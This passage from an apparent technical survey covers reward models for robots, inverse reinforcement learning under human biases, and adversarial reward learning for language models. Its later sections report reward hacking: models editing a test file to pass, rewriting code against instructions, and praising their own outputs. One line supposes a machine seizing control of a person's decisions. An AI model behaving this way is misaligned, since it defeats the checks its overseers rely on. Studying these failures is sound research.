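Policies trained with Robometer's help succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as those trained with the best alternative. The ratio was 2.4 when policies learned from a fixed set of good and bad recordings, and 4.5 when they imitated useful clips that Robometer had picked out of unlabelled data. In live practice, the ratio averaged 2.5 across two tasks. On a simple task, a policy that began with a 20 per cent success rate reached 85 per cent with Robometer and 55 per cent with RoboReward. On a two-stage task, it reached 70 per cent with Robometer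 and stayed at 20 per cent with RoboReward. The harder task contributed most to the average, with a ratio of 3.5 compared with about 1.5 on the simple task.

RoboReward often gave the highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object. The program ended an attempt as soon as the score indicated success, so the robot stopped early and learned to repeat the mistake. The comparison was somewhat unfair to RoboReward, whose designers meant it to score finished attempts. The researchers also used its smaller version, which had ranked attempts slightly better than the larger one in their tests. Each success rate came from 20 trials.

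### Progress does not rise evenly with time

Robometer's target of t/T, like PROGRESSOR's, is accurate only if every frame of an expert video advances the task by the same amount. Suppose a robot picks up a fork at frame 20, drops it at frame 40, picks it up again at frame 70 and lays it beside the plate at frame 100. The target is 0.2 at the first pickup and 0.7 at the second, although the robot has made no further progress. The target also keeps rising while the fork lies on the floor, so a model trained on many such videos gives credit for elapsed time.

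Even without mistakes, progress is uneven. Zhang and colleagues note that completing a major step can advance a task suddenly, while searching for an object or lining it up may take a long time with little visible change. People who split their time differently between steps will also produce different targets for the same situation.

Rewound videos teach the model that progress can decrease, but they don't look like real accidents. In a rewound video, the gripper carries a fork back to where it came from, whereas in a real accident the fork slips and falls. Zhang and colleagues warn that implausible synthetic failures can leave artefacts for a learner to exploit.

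Real errors are the obvious remedy. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, published 3,156 recordings of a robot turning parcels and scanning medicine bottles. All of them end in success, but 263 include a mistake, such as an empty grasp or a dropped object, followed by a recovery. Annotations mark the stages of each task and the frames in which something went wrong. The progress target rises steadily within a stage, falls during an error, and then rises again towards the end of the stage. If v is the progress before the error, L is the number of frames it lasts and α is the earlier rise per frame, the fall per frame is

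β = min(α, v/L)

If progress was 0.40 and rising by 0.01 per frame, an error lasting 20 frames lowers the target to 0.20. This is only an approximation, since dropping a bottle undoes the grasp at once, but the target moves in the right direction, while t/T would have risen to 0.60. A model that correctly lowers its score here would also do worse on the usual frame-order test, so Wang and colleagues compare the ranking of the scores with the ranking of the corrected targets.

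The REMORA model keeps a memory of earlier frames and outputs a probability for each level of progress. If an empty gripper could mean that the robot hasn't started or that it has nearly finished, the probabilities might peak at 0.1 and 0.9. The average, 0.5, would be wrong in both cases, so REMORA picks the peak closest to its previous estimate. On the bottle task, this gave an average error of 0.033, compared with 0.060 for the median of the same probabilities. SARM, an earlier method trained on the same targets, had an error of 0.035 and ranked the frames slightly better than REMORA, so the corrected targets may matter more than the new model. The bottle test had only 25 recordings with mistakes, and nobody trained a policy on the scores.

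The scores that general reward models give still tend to track elapsed time. The survey by Liang and colleagues includes a test of 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best final scores were good enough to rank whole attempts, but scores during an attempt tracked elapsed time more closely than the state of the task. RoboReward was good at filtering finished attempts but the worst at noticing when a robot had undone its own progress. None of the evaluators signalled when the camera view did not show the decisive detail.

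*RoboValue* (2026) adds a test of whether scores rise after a successful correction and fall again after a failed one. *FLORA*'s model found 53.3 per cent of the failed steps within attempts, compared with at most 11.7 per cent for the other models tested, but it also marked about 11 per cent of normal steps as failures.

### Judging unfamiliar robots

A model that only has to estimate whether the task succeeded at the end can ignore much of this difficulty. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) is one such model, trained on 52,598 episodes. It takes an instruction, ten frames from the main camera and the last frame from any other cameras, and outputs a probability of success.

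The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of two percentages: successes labelled correctly and failures labelled correctly. Random guessing would score 50 per cent on average. RoboJev's training data included the familiar robot but not the test recordings. The other column covers 459 episodes from laboratories and robots that were not part of RoboJev's robot-specific training.

| Model | Familiar robot | Unseen laboratories and robots |
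|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | 95.2% | 78.2% |
| The model RoboJev started from | 88.1% | 79.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, four frames only | 93.3% | 77.8% |
| Robometer | 67.7% | 59.8% |

The extra training helped on the familiar robot but not elsewhere. GPT-6 Astra did almost as well with fewer images, and it did better on two tasks missing from RoboJev's training, scoring 96.3 per cent to RoboJev's 92.5. Robometer's low figures partly reflect the fixed cut-off of 0.5. On the unseen robots, it scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure about 82 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent for RoboJev.

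RoboJev's probabilities were also less reliable on unfamiliar robots, where they were often too low. Chen recommends checking the cut-off on labelled local examples. Some videos are too unclear to judge; a person who labelled 200 clips from public datasets found 65 of them unclear. Some reward models also give contradictory scores to the same video when the instruction is reworded, a problem that *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) examines. Chen did not test RoboJev for this problem and has not yet used it to train a policy.

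### When true success is rare

An accurate reward model can still mislead a robot that rarely succeeds. Suppose a robot succeeds in 20 of 1,000 attempts. If the reward model accepts all 20 successes but also 5 per cent of the 980 failures, it rewards 49 failures, and only 29 per cent of the rewarded attempts were successful.

In general, the precision (here the share of accepted attempts that really succeeded) is

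precision = s × r / [s × r + (1 − s) × f]

where s is the true success rate, r is the recall (the share of successes that the model accepts) and f is the false-positive rate (the share of failures that it accepts). The table assumes that r is 1.

| True success rate | Precision with 5% false positives | Precision with 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 29% | 67% |
| 10% | 69% | 92% |
| 50% | 95% | 99% |

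A false-positive rate of 5 per cent is realistic for a good model. If RoboJev's error rate on the familiar robot were the same for successes and failures, its false-positive rate would be 4.8 per cent. When only 2 per cent of attempts succeed, a model can accept only about one failure in 440 if it is to reach 90 per cent precision. Low precision is therefore a bigger problem at the start of training, when successes are rarest and guidance matters most.

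*Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares the precision and recall of Robometer with those of Qwen3-VL, which was not trained specifically to judge robot videos. The comparison used about 10,000 attempts in each of four groups of tasks from LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks.

| Tasks | Qwen3-VL precision | Qwen3-VL recall | Robometer precision | Robometer recall |
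|---|---|---|---|---|
| New objects | 90.6% | 91.8% | 94.3% | 94.8% |
| New goals | 61.1% | 24.5% | 27.5% | 8.9% |

Both models did well on new objects but poorly on new goals, even though Robometer's training data included LIBERO. So an average score over many tasks can hide a kind of task on which the reward is mostly wrong.

Wang and colleagues then trained policies inside a video generator that predicts what the camera would see after each action. The generator sometimes shows a success when the attempt would really fail. So whenever Qwen3-VL accepted an attempt, the program generated a second video from the same actions with fresh random noise, and discarded the attempt if Qwen3-VL rejected that video. The average success rate was 43.4 per cent before training, and training raised it to 49.4 per cent without the second check and 52.3 per cent with it. If errors were independent, two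 checks that each had a 5 per cent false positive rate would accept only 0.25 per cent of failures. Precision would then rise from 29 to 89 per cent when 2 per cent of attempts truly succeeded. But a second check doesn't help when the same error leads Qwen3-VL to accept both videos.

False positives can merely slow the learner down or teach it the wrong task, depending on which failures they reward. If the model accepts a random 5 per cent of all failures, a policy with success rate s earns an average reward of s + 0.05(1 − s), or 0.05 + 0.95s. This average still rises with s, so the best policy is unchanged, but the learner needs more attempts to find it.

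Now suppose that the robot moved the wrong object in all 49 false positives. Many training methods penalise a policy for straying from its starting behaviour. The best policy under such a penalty multiplies the starting probability of each outcome by exp(reward / penalty strength), then rescales the results to add up to 1. If this makes every accepted outcome 50 times as likely relative to the rejected ones, success rises from 2 to 23 per cent, but moving the wrong object rises from 4.9 to 56 per cent, which someone tracking only the success rate would miss.

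The drawer-opening test in *CriticHack* shows how large this effect can be. The robot had to open the middle drawer. Training on Robometer's score raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's true measure of completion raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer openings by 1.6 points. Robometer had looked accurate beforehand because it scored a random success above a random failure 85 per cent of the time, but most of those failures were easy to recognise because the robot had achieved little. When the failure was an open wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54 per cent of the time, barely better than chance.

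The policies behaved the same way on a real arm, where they opened the wrong drawer in 24.2 per cent of trials after training on Robometer's score and 10.0 per cent after training on true completion. The researchers could predict the effect before training by checking whether a type of failure scored higher than the attempts it would replace. They also found a fix that needs no labels, which is to redraw each video with every object that the instruction doesn't name back in its starting position and have Robometer score the redrawn version. Opening the wrong drawer then doesn't raise the score, because the redrawn video shows that drawer where it began. Training on this score raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9 points.

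## When people do not act as the method assumes

A learner that infers goals from behaviour has to decide whether an unexpected action was a mistake, without an instruction to check it against. Suppose a commuter takes the coast road to work every day in the false belief that the motorway is always jammed. The Boltzmann model allows for mistakes but treats them as independent accidents. With β = 2 and a difference in value of 1 between the roads, each trip multiplies the odds that the commuter wants the view rather than a quick journey by 7.4, and five trips multiply them by about 22,000.

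People often make systematic mistakes. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, an error psychologists call the planning fallacy. A learner that instead attributed the missed deadline to a weakness for short-term rewards might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night, and delete the paper so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

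### Separating wants from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a learner cannot separate what people want from the mistakes they make, however long it watches them, unless it starts with some assumptions about people. They describe a person as a reward R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skills, biases and false beliefs. The learner can observe only the resulting policy, p(R). Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows this policy perfectly, in every situation, to make its task as easy as possible.

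Many pairs of planner and reward produce the same policy. A planner that ignores the reward and always outputs the observed policy can be paired with any reward, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward. Watching an expert in more environments can reduce the ambiguity from reward shaping, but it doesn't help here, because some planner paired with any reward can still account for what the person does in all of them. Whatever the robot does, there is a reward under which its loss is at least half the maximum possible loss.

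Preferring the simplest explanation does not reliably rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward. Such a program needs only one more step to produce the person's policy, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. Three absurd explanations come close to this minimum because each consists of the policy and a few extra lines of code. They appear below as applied to the commuter, along with the reasonable explanation and its opposite.

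| Explanation | What the commuter wants | How the commuter chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | To get to work quickly | Plans well, but believes the motorway is jammed |
| Indifferent | Nothing | Follows the observed policy whatever the reward |
| Greedy | To take each observed action for its own sake | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Anti-greedy | To avoid each observed action | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
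| Negated | To get to work slowly | Plans as in the reasonable explanation, but for the opposite of the reward |

The negated explanation is only two minus signs longer than the reasonable one, so a preference for simplicity gives the learner little reason to favor what the person wants over its exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the reasonable explanation is much longer than the absurd ones, because it has to state the exact size of every bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, so a reasonable explanation contains judgements that nobody could infer from the behaviour alone. The conjecture is unproven. If it is false, the reasonable explanation could be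 the shortest of all, but it would be shorter by only about the few lines of code needed to build an absurd one.

The result depends on the programming language. In a contrived language, a single symbol could stand for the correct explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann limit their claim to languages in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign or finding the largest number in a list, can be written briefly, which is a mild restriction. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem either.

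The ambiguity has practical consequences once a machine can influence people. If someone buys a product because a manipulative advert interfered with their judgement, an advertising system may infer that they like the product. But attributing mistakes to people is risky too. If a machine infers a person's true reward, and also infers that the person pursues it badly, it can increase the inferred reward by taking control of the person's decisions.

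### What a learner can assume

Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless. People often agree when they judge each other's goals, so they must share assumptions beyond a preference for simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and a designer can build them into a learner.

One such assumption is that people are fairly good at getting what they want. This rules out the anti-greedy and negated explanations, in which the commuter works against their own reward. It doesn't rule out the greedy explanation, because someone who values each action for its own sake gets the highest possible reward by doing what they did. To rule that out, the learner must also assume something else, for example that rewards depend on states and not on actions.

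Researchers have also built known biases into IRL, including hyperbolic discounting (giving too much weight to immediate rewards), attitudes to risk, and false beliefs about the environment. A learner that allows for false beliefs could identify the commuter's mistake if they switched to the motorway on the day a traffic report said it was clear. But these methods can be badly wrong if the person has a different bias from the one assumed, as the example of the student shows.

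The learner can also gather more evidence, for example by asking people what they want. Given a person's goal in some tasks, the learner can infer how that person tends to go wrong and correct for this in other tasks. But what people say is also behaviour, and interpreting it requires assuming that they know what they want and report it honestly. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of the questions can change how people describe their values.

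In one poker example, Alice holds a full house and can lose to Bob only if he has four tens. She stays in the game. She may want to win money and have judged from the cards that her hand is probably better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his confidence that he has the tens. These two rewards are exact opposites. Watching Alice play when she knows Bob's cards would show which reward she has, but only if the observer assumes that she plays sensibly and wants the same thing each time.

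### How much error a model tolerates

A learner needs a model of human behaviour, and that model will never be exactly right. Skalse and Abate note that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science. They therefore ask how wrong a model can be before the inferred reward is wrong too.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) gives a formal definition. Let f be the behavioural model that the learner assumes, and let g describe how the person really turns a reward into a policy. If the person's reward is R*, the learner observes g(R*) and picks a reward R_h that satisfies

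f(R_h) = g(R*)

The model f is robust to g if, when the person follows g, every reward the learner could infer by assuming f is close enough to the true reward R*. The same must hold when the person does follow f, and f must be able to explain any policy that g produces. In this paper, "close enough" can mean either that the two rewards have the same optimal policies or that they rank all policies in the same order.

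| Assumed model | Errors allowed if the optimal policies must be right | Errors allowed if the whole order must be right |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | None | None, and the order may be wrong even without an error |
| Boltzmann | Any, as long as the person tries every action sometimes and the best ones most often | A wrong noise level, β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but they have no simple description | A wrong weight on randomness |

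A learner that assumes perfect optimality can't tolerate any error, because it treats each action the person takes as one of the best and each action they leave out as worse. Any slip therefore changes its conclusion about which actions are best. Under the Boltzmann model, a wrong β only rescales the inferred reward, which leaves the order of the policies unchanged. If only the optimal policies matter, a Boltzmann learner can also cope with people who are much more or less erratic than it assumes, but not with the commuter, whose mistake is also their most frequent choice.

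None of these models tolerates any error in the discount factor. In the earlier detour example, two rewards that explained the same behaviour with a discount factor of 0.9 came apart with 0.99. The gap between the factors can be much smaller. Suppose the learner assumes γ₁ while the person uses γ₂, and change a reward by adding γ₁x for starting the detour and subtracting x at the next step. The learner can't distinguish the new reward from the old one, but under γ₂ the value of the detour changes by

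γ₁x − γ₂x = (γ₁ − γ₂)x

If the factors are 0.99 and 0.991, setting x to 10,000 still changes the value by 10.

Skalse and Abate suggested in 2023 that similar discount factors would presumably lead to similar rewards. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) tests this with a distance between rewards that ignores shaping, redistribution and scale. The distance is 0 if two rewards put all policies in the same order, 1 if they put them in the opposite order, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. The paper proves that if shaping doesn't affect a model's predictions, any error in the discount factor, however small, can leave the inferred reward at a distance of 0.5 or more from the true one. The only exception is an environment in which actions have no effect. An analogous result holds for errors in the transition probabilities.

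Small errors in the observed policy can have the same effect. If a person hardly cares about the outcome, a Boltzmann model predicts almost random behaviour, and almost the same behaviour if they had the opposite preference. Considering only large rewards doesn't help, because a large reward can consist almost entirely of shaping.

### Whether the worst case is typical

These theorems concern guarantees, which a single pair of rewards can break. Few people have a reward like the one in the example with x = 10,000, where the person would gain 9,900 for starting a detour and lose 10,000 one step later.

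Skalse and Abate discuss how to take this into account. Suppose there is a 95 per cent probability that the true reward belongs to some set of likely rewards, and the method picks from this set whenever it can. If the model is robust within the set, the inferred reward will be close enough at least 95 per cent of the time. But the designer has to choose a set that contains the true reward, and restricting the rewards can make the problem trivial. For instance, if only one transition has a reward, discounting doesn't affect which policies are optimal, so an error in the discount factor is harmless.

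Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They found conditions under which a more accurate human model always leads to a more accurate reward, and in their simulations of several biases, small errors in the model caused only small errors in the reward. Skalse and Abate object that one of these conditions is that a single reward fits best, which is rare in practice. They also object to measuring error as the ordinary distance between two lists of numbers, because two rewards with small values can be very close by this measure and still lead to opposite behaviour. The simulations are still some evidence that typical errors do less harm than the worst ones.

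### Biases that make goals easier to infer

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested how much particular biases matter. They used simulated people, because nobody knows a real person's true reward with enough certainty to check the answer. A rational planner values a state by taking the best available action and adding its immediate reward to the discounted value of what follows, averaged over the possible outcomes. Chan and colleagues changed one part of this calculation at a time to create eight kinds of irrationality:

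- choosing actions with Boltzmann noise
- overestimating one's control over events
- being too optimistic or too pessimistic about outcomes
- feeling losses and gains out of proportion to their size
- caring about the best moment instead of the total
- being short-sighted, in three versions: heavy discounting, planning only a few steps ahead, and hyperbolic discounting.

The first tests used 20 small random environments with 64 possible rewards. The learner received up to 30 steps of behaviour and calculated the exact posterior over the rewards. When it was given the type and strength of the person's bias, seven of the eight biases could make inference more accurate than with a perfectly rational person. The exception was the distorted sense of gains and losses. This comparison used the best strength for each bias, and many other strengths made inference worse.

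A bias can make a person's rewards easier to infer, as an example on a slippery grid shows. A large reward lies beyond a hole in the ice, and a smaller one is closer. A rational walker always goes round the hole to the large reward, so an observer can't tell from the route whether the small reward is worth 1 or nothing. A walker who plans only five steps ahead goes to the small reward if it is worth anything, so an observer can tell from that walker's route whether it is.

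A learner with the wrong model of a walker's behaviour can draw the wrong conclusion about the walker's goals. For example, a walker who plans at most four steps ahead may head for the nearer of two rewards because the other is too far away to be considered. A learner that assumes Boltzmann behaviour would infer that the nearer reward is worth nearly as much to the walker as the distant one, or more.

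Chan and colleagues found a similar benefit in a driving simulator, where a car had to merge into traffic and the driver had one of four possible rewards. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged similarly under every reward. Drivers who planned three or five steps ahead overtook by leaving the road if their reward put enough weight on speed. With the correct model, the geometric mean of the probability the learner assigned to the true reward was 0.50 for three-step planners, 0.44 for five-step planners and 0.25, no better than guessing, for seven-step planners.

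In both the random environments and the driving simulator, assuming Boltzmann behaviour when the person had another bias did far more harm than the biases themselves. Sometimes the learner would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its prior. But an approximate model of the bias often helped. Knowing the kind of bias but not its strength usually led to better inference than assuming Boltzmann behaviour. Even confusing heavy discounting with a short planning horizon usually gave better results than that assumption.

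Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task, which would at least make the bias known in advance. However, each simulated person had only one bias, while real people have a mixture of them, some of which psychologists may not have discovered yet.

### Learning the biases from data

Shah and colleagues tried to avoid specifying the bias in advance. They trained a neural network as a planner that takes a map and a reward and outputs a policy. Once the network has learned how a person plans, a program can hold it fixed and adjust the reward until the network's policy matches the person's behaviour on a new map.

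Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies here, so Shah and colleagues had to add assumptions. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks, and compared two ways of ruling out absurd planners. In one version, the network learned from 7,000 tasks with known rewards before inferring the reward in 1,000 others. In the other, it was given none of the rewards but first learned to imitate a simulated optimal planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together. The second version therefore assumes that people are close to optimal.

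The tests used 12 simulated demonstrators on 14-by-14 grids. Six were an optimal planner and five biased planners, and the other six were noisy versions of these. The table shows the share of the maximum possible reward that an optimal planner would earn by following the inferred reward.

| Planner used for inference | All 12 demonstrators | Optimal demonstrator | Boltzmann demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
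| Network, assumes optimal behaviour | 67.0% | 87.3% | 8.5% |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann behaviour | 79.7% | 73.9% | 90.7% |
| Network, learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 91.4% |
| Network, adjusted from an optimal start | 86.4% | 88.5% | 91.3% |
| Network, adjusted from a random start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Exact planner, assumes near-optimal behaviour | 71.9% | 98.1% | 8.7% |

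Learning the planner worked better on average than assuming the wrong one. But Shah and colleagues conclude that the network's inaccuracy lowered performance more than learning the bias raised it, because the exact planner reached 98.1 per cent with the optimal demonstrator. Their conclusion holds for most demonstrators without noise. Over all 12 demonstrators, though, the exact planner did worse than both successful learned versions, because it failed almost completely with some of the noisy ones. An exact planner with the right noise level might have done better than all of them.

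The random start shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. It produced almost useless rewards, yet it was the best at predicting what the demonstrators would do after the walls moved. It correctly predicted 72.4 per cent of the optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 63.6 per cent for the optimal start. A method can therefore predict behaviour well, even in new surroundings, without learning what the person wants.

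### People who are still learning

Shah and colleagues assume that a person's way of planning stays the same, but people improve with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries many film genres before discovering that they like thrillers most. An observer who treated the early choices as considered ones would get the person's tastes wrong.

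One of two models of a person who is still learning what they like is the no-regret learner, who may make any mistakes at first, as long as the average loss per choice, compared with always choosing the best option, shrinks to zero. The observer can then predict that the person's latest choice is their favourite. If every choice is made in the same situation, the observer loses at most 1 more in total than the person does. For example, if someone lost a total of 30 over 1,000 films while finding out what they like, the observer would lose at most 31.

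The observer may learn only which option the person likes best, because a no-regret learner may reveal as little as a perfect expert. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that for any method of estimating the full reward, there is a no-regret learner for whom the error never shrinks to zero.

In the other model, the person chooses by the Boltzmann rule from their current estimate of each option's value, and these estimates become accurate over time. The observer can then recover the whole reward from how often the person chooses each option. If β is 1 and the person ends up choosing thrillers 60 per cent of the time, comedies 30 per cent and documentaries 10 per cent, then thrillers are worth log 2, or 0.69, more than comedies, and comedies are worth log 3, or 1.10, more than documentaries. Early choices distort these shares, but their influence fades as the record grows. Abdel Sadek and colleagues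 proved that this works both for a single repeated choice and for tasks with many states. They also conjecture how quickly an observer can match the person's final policy, but do not prove it.

Both models assume that the person's mistakes eventually disappear. But the commuter who never checks the motorway will never discover their mistake, and an observer who waits for the commuter's choices to settle will conclude that the commuter likes the coast road.

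## Learning rewards from written human examples

A language model can learn from human-written answers much as a robot learns from demonstrations, with the answers as the demonstrations and the model as the policy. As in GAIL, the reward comes from a discriminator trained to distinguish the model's answers from the human ones. The discriminator is usually also a language model, and it normally gives one score for the whole answer.

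In mathematics and programming, software can often check an answer by comparing it with a known result or running tests. Developers use these checks as rewards to train models to reason, meaning to write out intermediate steps before answering. Nobody can write such a check for a poem or a financial analysis. Developers can pay people to compare answers, but this is slow and expensive. They can also use supervised fine-tuning, which is behavioural cloning for text, but most published answers omit the reasoning behind them, so a model that copies them is not trained to reason before answering.

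### Choosing between two answers

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, introduced RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization), which needs only questions and expert answers. A model can reach the same answer a through many different lines of reasoning z, so the probability of the expert's answer to a question q is a sum over all of them:

π(a | q) = Σ π(a, z | q), summed over z

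This sum has far too many terms to compute. RARO avoids it by learning a reward for the answer alone, with a penalty that keeps the policy close to a reference model. The reward then determines how probable each answer is under the best policy, through an exponential rule like that of maximum entropy IRL, and the learning rule is similar too. In practice, a critic supplies the reward:

1. The policy reads a question, writes out its reasoning and gives an answer. It does this 16 times for each question.
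2. The critic sees the question, the expert's answer and one of the policy's answers, without knowing which is which. It writes out its own reasoning, then picks the answer it thinks is the expert's or declares a tie.
3. The policy earns 1 if the critic picks its answer, 0.6 for a tie and 0 otherwise. The critic earns 1 for picking the expert's answer, 0.55 for a tie and 0 otherwise.
4. Reinforcement learning improves both roles together. A single language model plays both.

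With these values, the critic does best to pick a winner only when it is more than 55 per cent sure. (For poems, a tie earned the critic 0.5.)

Cai and colleagues tested each part of the method by removing it while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics. The full method reached 41.3 per cent accuracy. When the critic judged single answers instead of pairs, the policy's reward became very noisy and accuracy fell to 36.9 per cent. Without the option of a tie, accuracy was 38.6 per cent. When the critic did not write out its reasoning, it labelled every pair a tie, so the policy had nothing to learn from and accuracy was 35.9 per cent.

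The largest drop, to 35.4 per cent, came from training the critic only on the policy's latest answers. The policy then cycled through old tricks that the critic no longer detected. RARO prevents this by drawing half of the critic's training pairs from earlier rounds. Using separate models for the policy and the critic gave 39.4 per cent, a difference that chance could explain.

The table shows the main results. Countdown is a puzzle in which the model must combine four numbers to make 24.

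| Task | Starting model | Best other method without a checker | RARO | Reward from a checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| Mathematics, 7 billion parameters | 44.2% | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poems preferred to the human poem, 7 billion parameters | 1.2% | 5.9% | 25.0% | none exists |

On Countdown, the model learned to try combinations, identify when a result was too high or too low, and try again. The expert answers had not directly taught it to do this.

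The poems are the only human demonstrations here, since GPT-5 wrote the Countdown answers and the mathematics data supplied only final answers. Results were also weakest for poetry, where GPT-5, as judge, still preferred the human poem to the model's three times out of four. The rewards for both roles oscillated during training, and Cai and colleagues note that the critic may prefer very different answers at different stages. The final critic therefore doesn't give a stable account of what makes a good poem.

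### When the model's output is as good as the real one

Ties matter most when the two answers are almost the same. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the Qwen Team trained a language model to predict what a computer environment, such as a terminal or a website, would return after each command. One reward they tried came from a judge that decided whether a prediction could plausibly have come from the real environment. Training barely converged, because the judge rejected too many good predictions. When a prediction is identical to the real output, no judge can tell them apart, so the verdict is noise. The same kind of false negative hurts GAIL when the learner succeeds.

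The reward that worked scored each prediction on five qualities, including format and factual accuracy, and added rule-based checks for some of the data. It also had a weakness, because the model learned to praise itself, for example by stating that the operation had succeeded with every field correct. The rule-based checks helped limit this.

This failure shows the danger of forcing a choice between equally good outputs. Under RARO, two identical answers can earn the policy a steady 0.6 instead of a random 0 or 1. The failure does not show that RARO's approach is unsound, because the model was imitating computers rather than people, and the Qwen Team do not say that the judge learned alongside it.

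### Adding a correctness check

Even where a check exists, it may cover only part of what people want. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combine the two signals by multiplying them:

reward = C × D

C is 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 if it fails, and D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the answer is a demonstration. A working bug fix that the discriminator rates 70 per cent likely to be a demonstration gets a reward of 0.7, while a broken one gets 0 regardless of the discriminator's estimate.

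They tested this method, VARL, on 22,000 human repairs to faulty programs. A model trained only on whether its program passed the tests learned to rewrite programs from scratch, although it was instructed not to. VARL raised accuracy from 50 to 65 per cent, about as much as training on the tests alone, and its changes were about as small as people's.

For stories, the "check" was another language model's preference between the model's story and a human one. VARL raised the model's win rate from 2 to 22 per cent. Training on the preference alone produced slightly more wins, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10 per cent of human stories.

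The discriminator can also discourage cheating. In a version of Countdown, the model writes its solution in one file and can pass by editing the file that contains the test. Models that were fine-tuned and then rewarded for passing the test cheated more than 96 per cent of the time, even with a penalty for diverging from the fine-tuned model. The model trained with VARL cheated 1 per cent of the time, and its true accuracy rose from 20 to 60 per cent. Its cheating increased briefly early in training, then fell, probably because the discriminator had learned to recognise it.

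Another AI model had written the demonstrations, and a tenth of them contained the same cheat. VARL's model cheated less often than that. Damani and colleagues caution that this protection depends on the demonstrations containing the desired behaviour.

### A reward that people can read

When a discriminator reads whole answers, it is hard to tell which features affect its output. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) limits the discriminator's input to eight numbers. Two are scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from a separate language model, five describe the topic, and one is the length. The paper's method, PARED, fits a logistic model to these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products, giving 44 weights that a person can inspect. The reward is log D, where D is the discriminator's output.

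Despite the paper's title, AI models wrote the demonstrations. In the main tests, GPT-5.1 answered 2,000 prompts twice, once for adults and once for children, and PARED learned a separate reward for each audience. The table shows how often a judge preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's, ignoring ties.

| Training | Share of wins |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the demonstrations | 79.0% |
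| PARED alone | 72.1% |
| Fine-tuning, then the average of helpfulness and harmlessness as reward | 73.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% |

The last two rows suggest that PARED learned something from the demonstrations about how to weigh the properties. But the order reversed with another starting model, where the simple average won 75.9 per cent and PARED won 61.8 per cent.

When the researchers froze the reward during training, the model's average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens (pieces of words), while the demonstrations averaged 532. Because the reward was readable, they could trace this growth to its weights, which gave longer answers a higher reward for both audiences. By the end of training, the frozen discriminator usually rated the model's answers as more expert than the demonstrations written by the expert.

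Refitting the weights as the model changed kept answers near 648 tokens and raised the win rate from 58.1 to 85.8 per cent. Freezing the reward but removing length from the list worked almost as well, with a win rate of 83.7 per cent. PARED can't learn anything the eight scores leave out. If the demonstrators always admitted uncertainty, for example, PARED would reward this only if one of the scores reflected it.

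### A larger judge

RARO did not match training with a checker, and its critic can't be larger than its policy because they are the same model. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman et al., 2026) uses a separate judge, which can be any size. The judge reads the question and one answer, without the reasoning, and outputs the probability that the answer is a reference. That probability is the only reward in the paper's method, RAL. To keep the judge from getting too far ahead of the policy, RAL skips most of the judge's updates while the judge's accuracy is above a threshold.

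The table gives scores on three tasks that have a correct answer, which RAL did not use as a reward. The maximum score is 1. In the second task, a well-formed wrong answer earns 0.2.

| Task | Fine-tuning | Reward from a checker | RAL, judge as large as the policy | RAL, largest judge shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply two four-digit numbers | 0.005 | 0.938 | 0.861 | 0.949 |
| Countdown with an editable test file | 0.449 | 0.858 | 0.718 | 0.878 |
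| Work out a molecule's formula | 0.945 | 0.679 | 0.773 | 0.816 |

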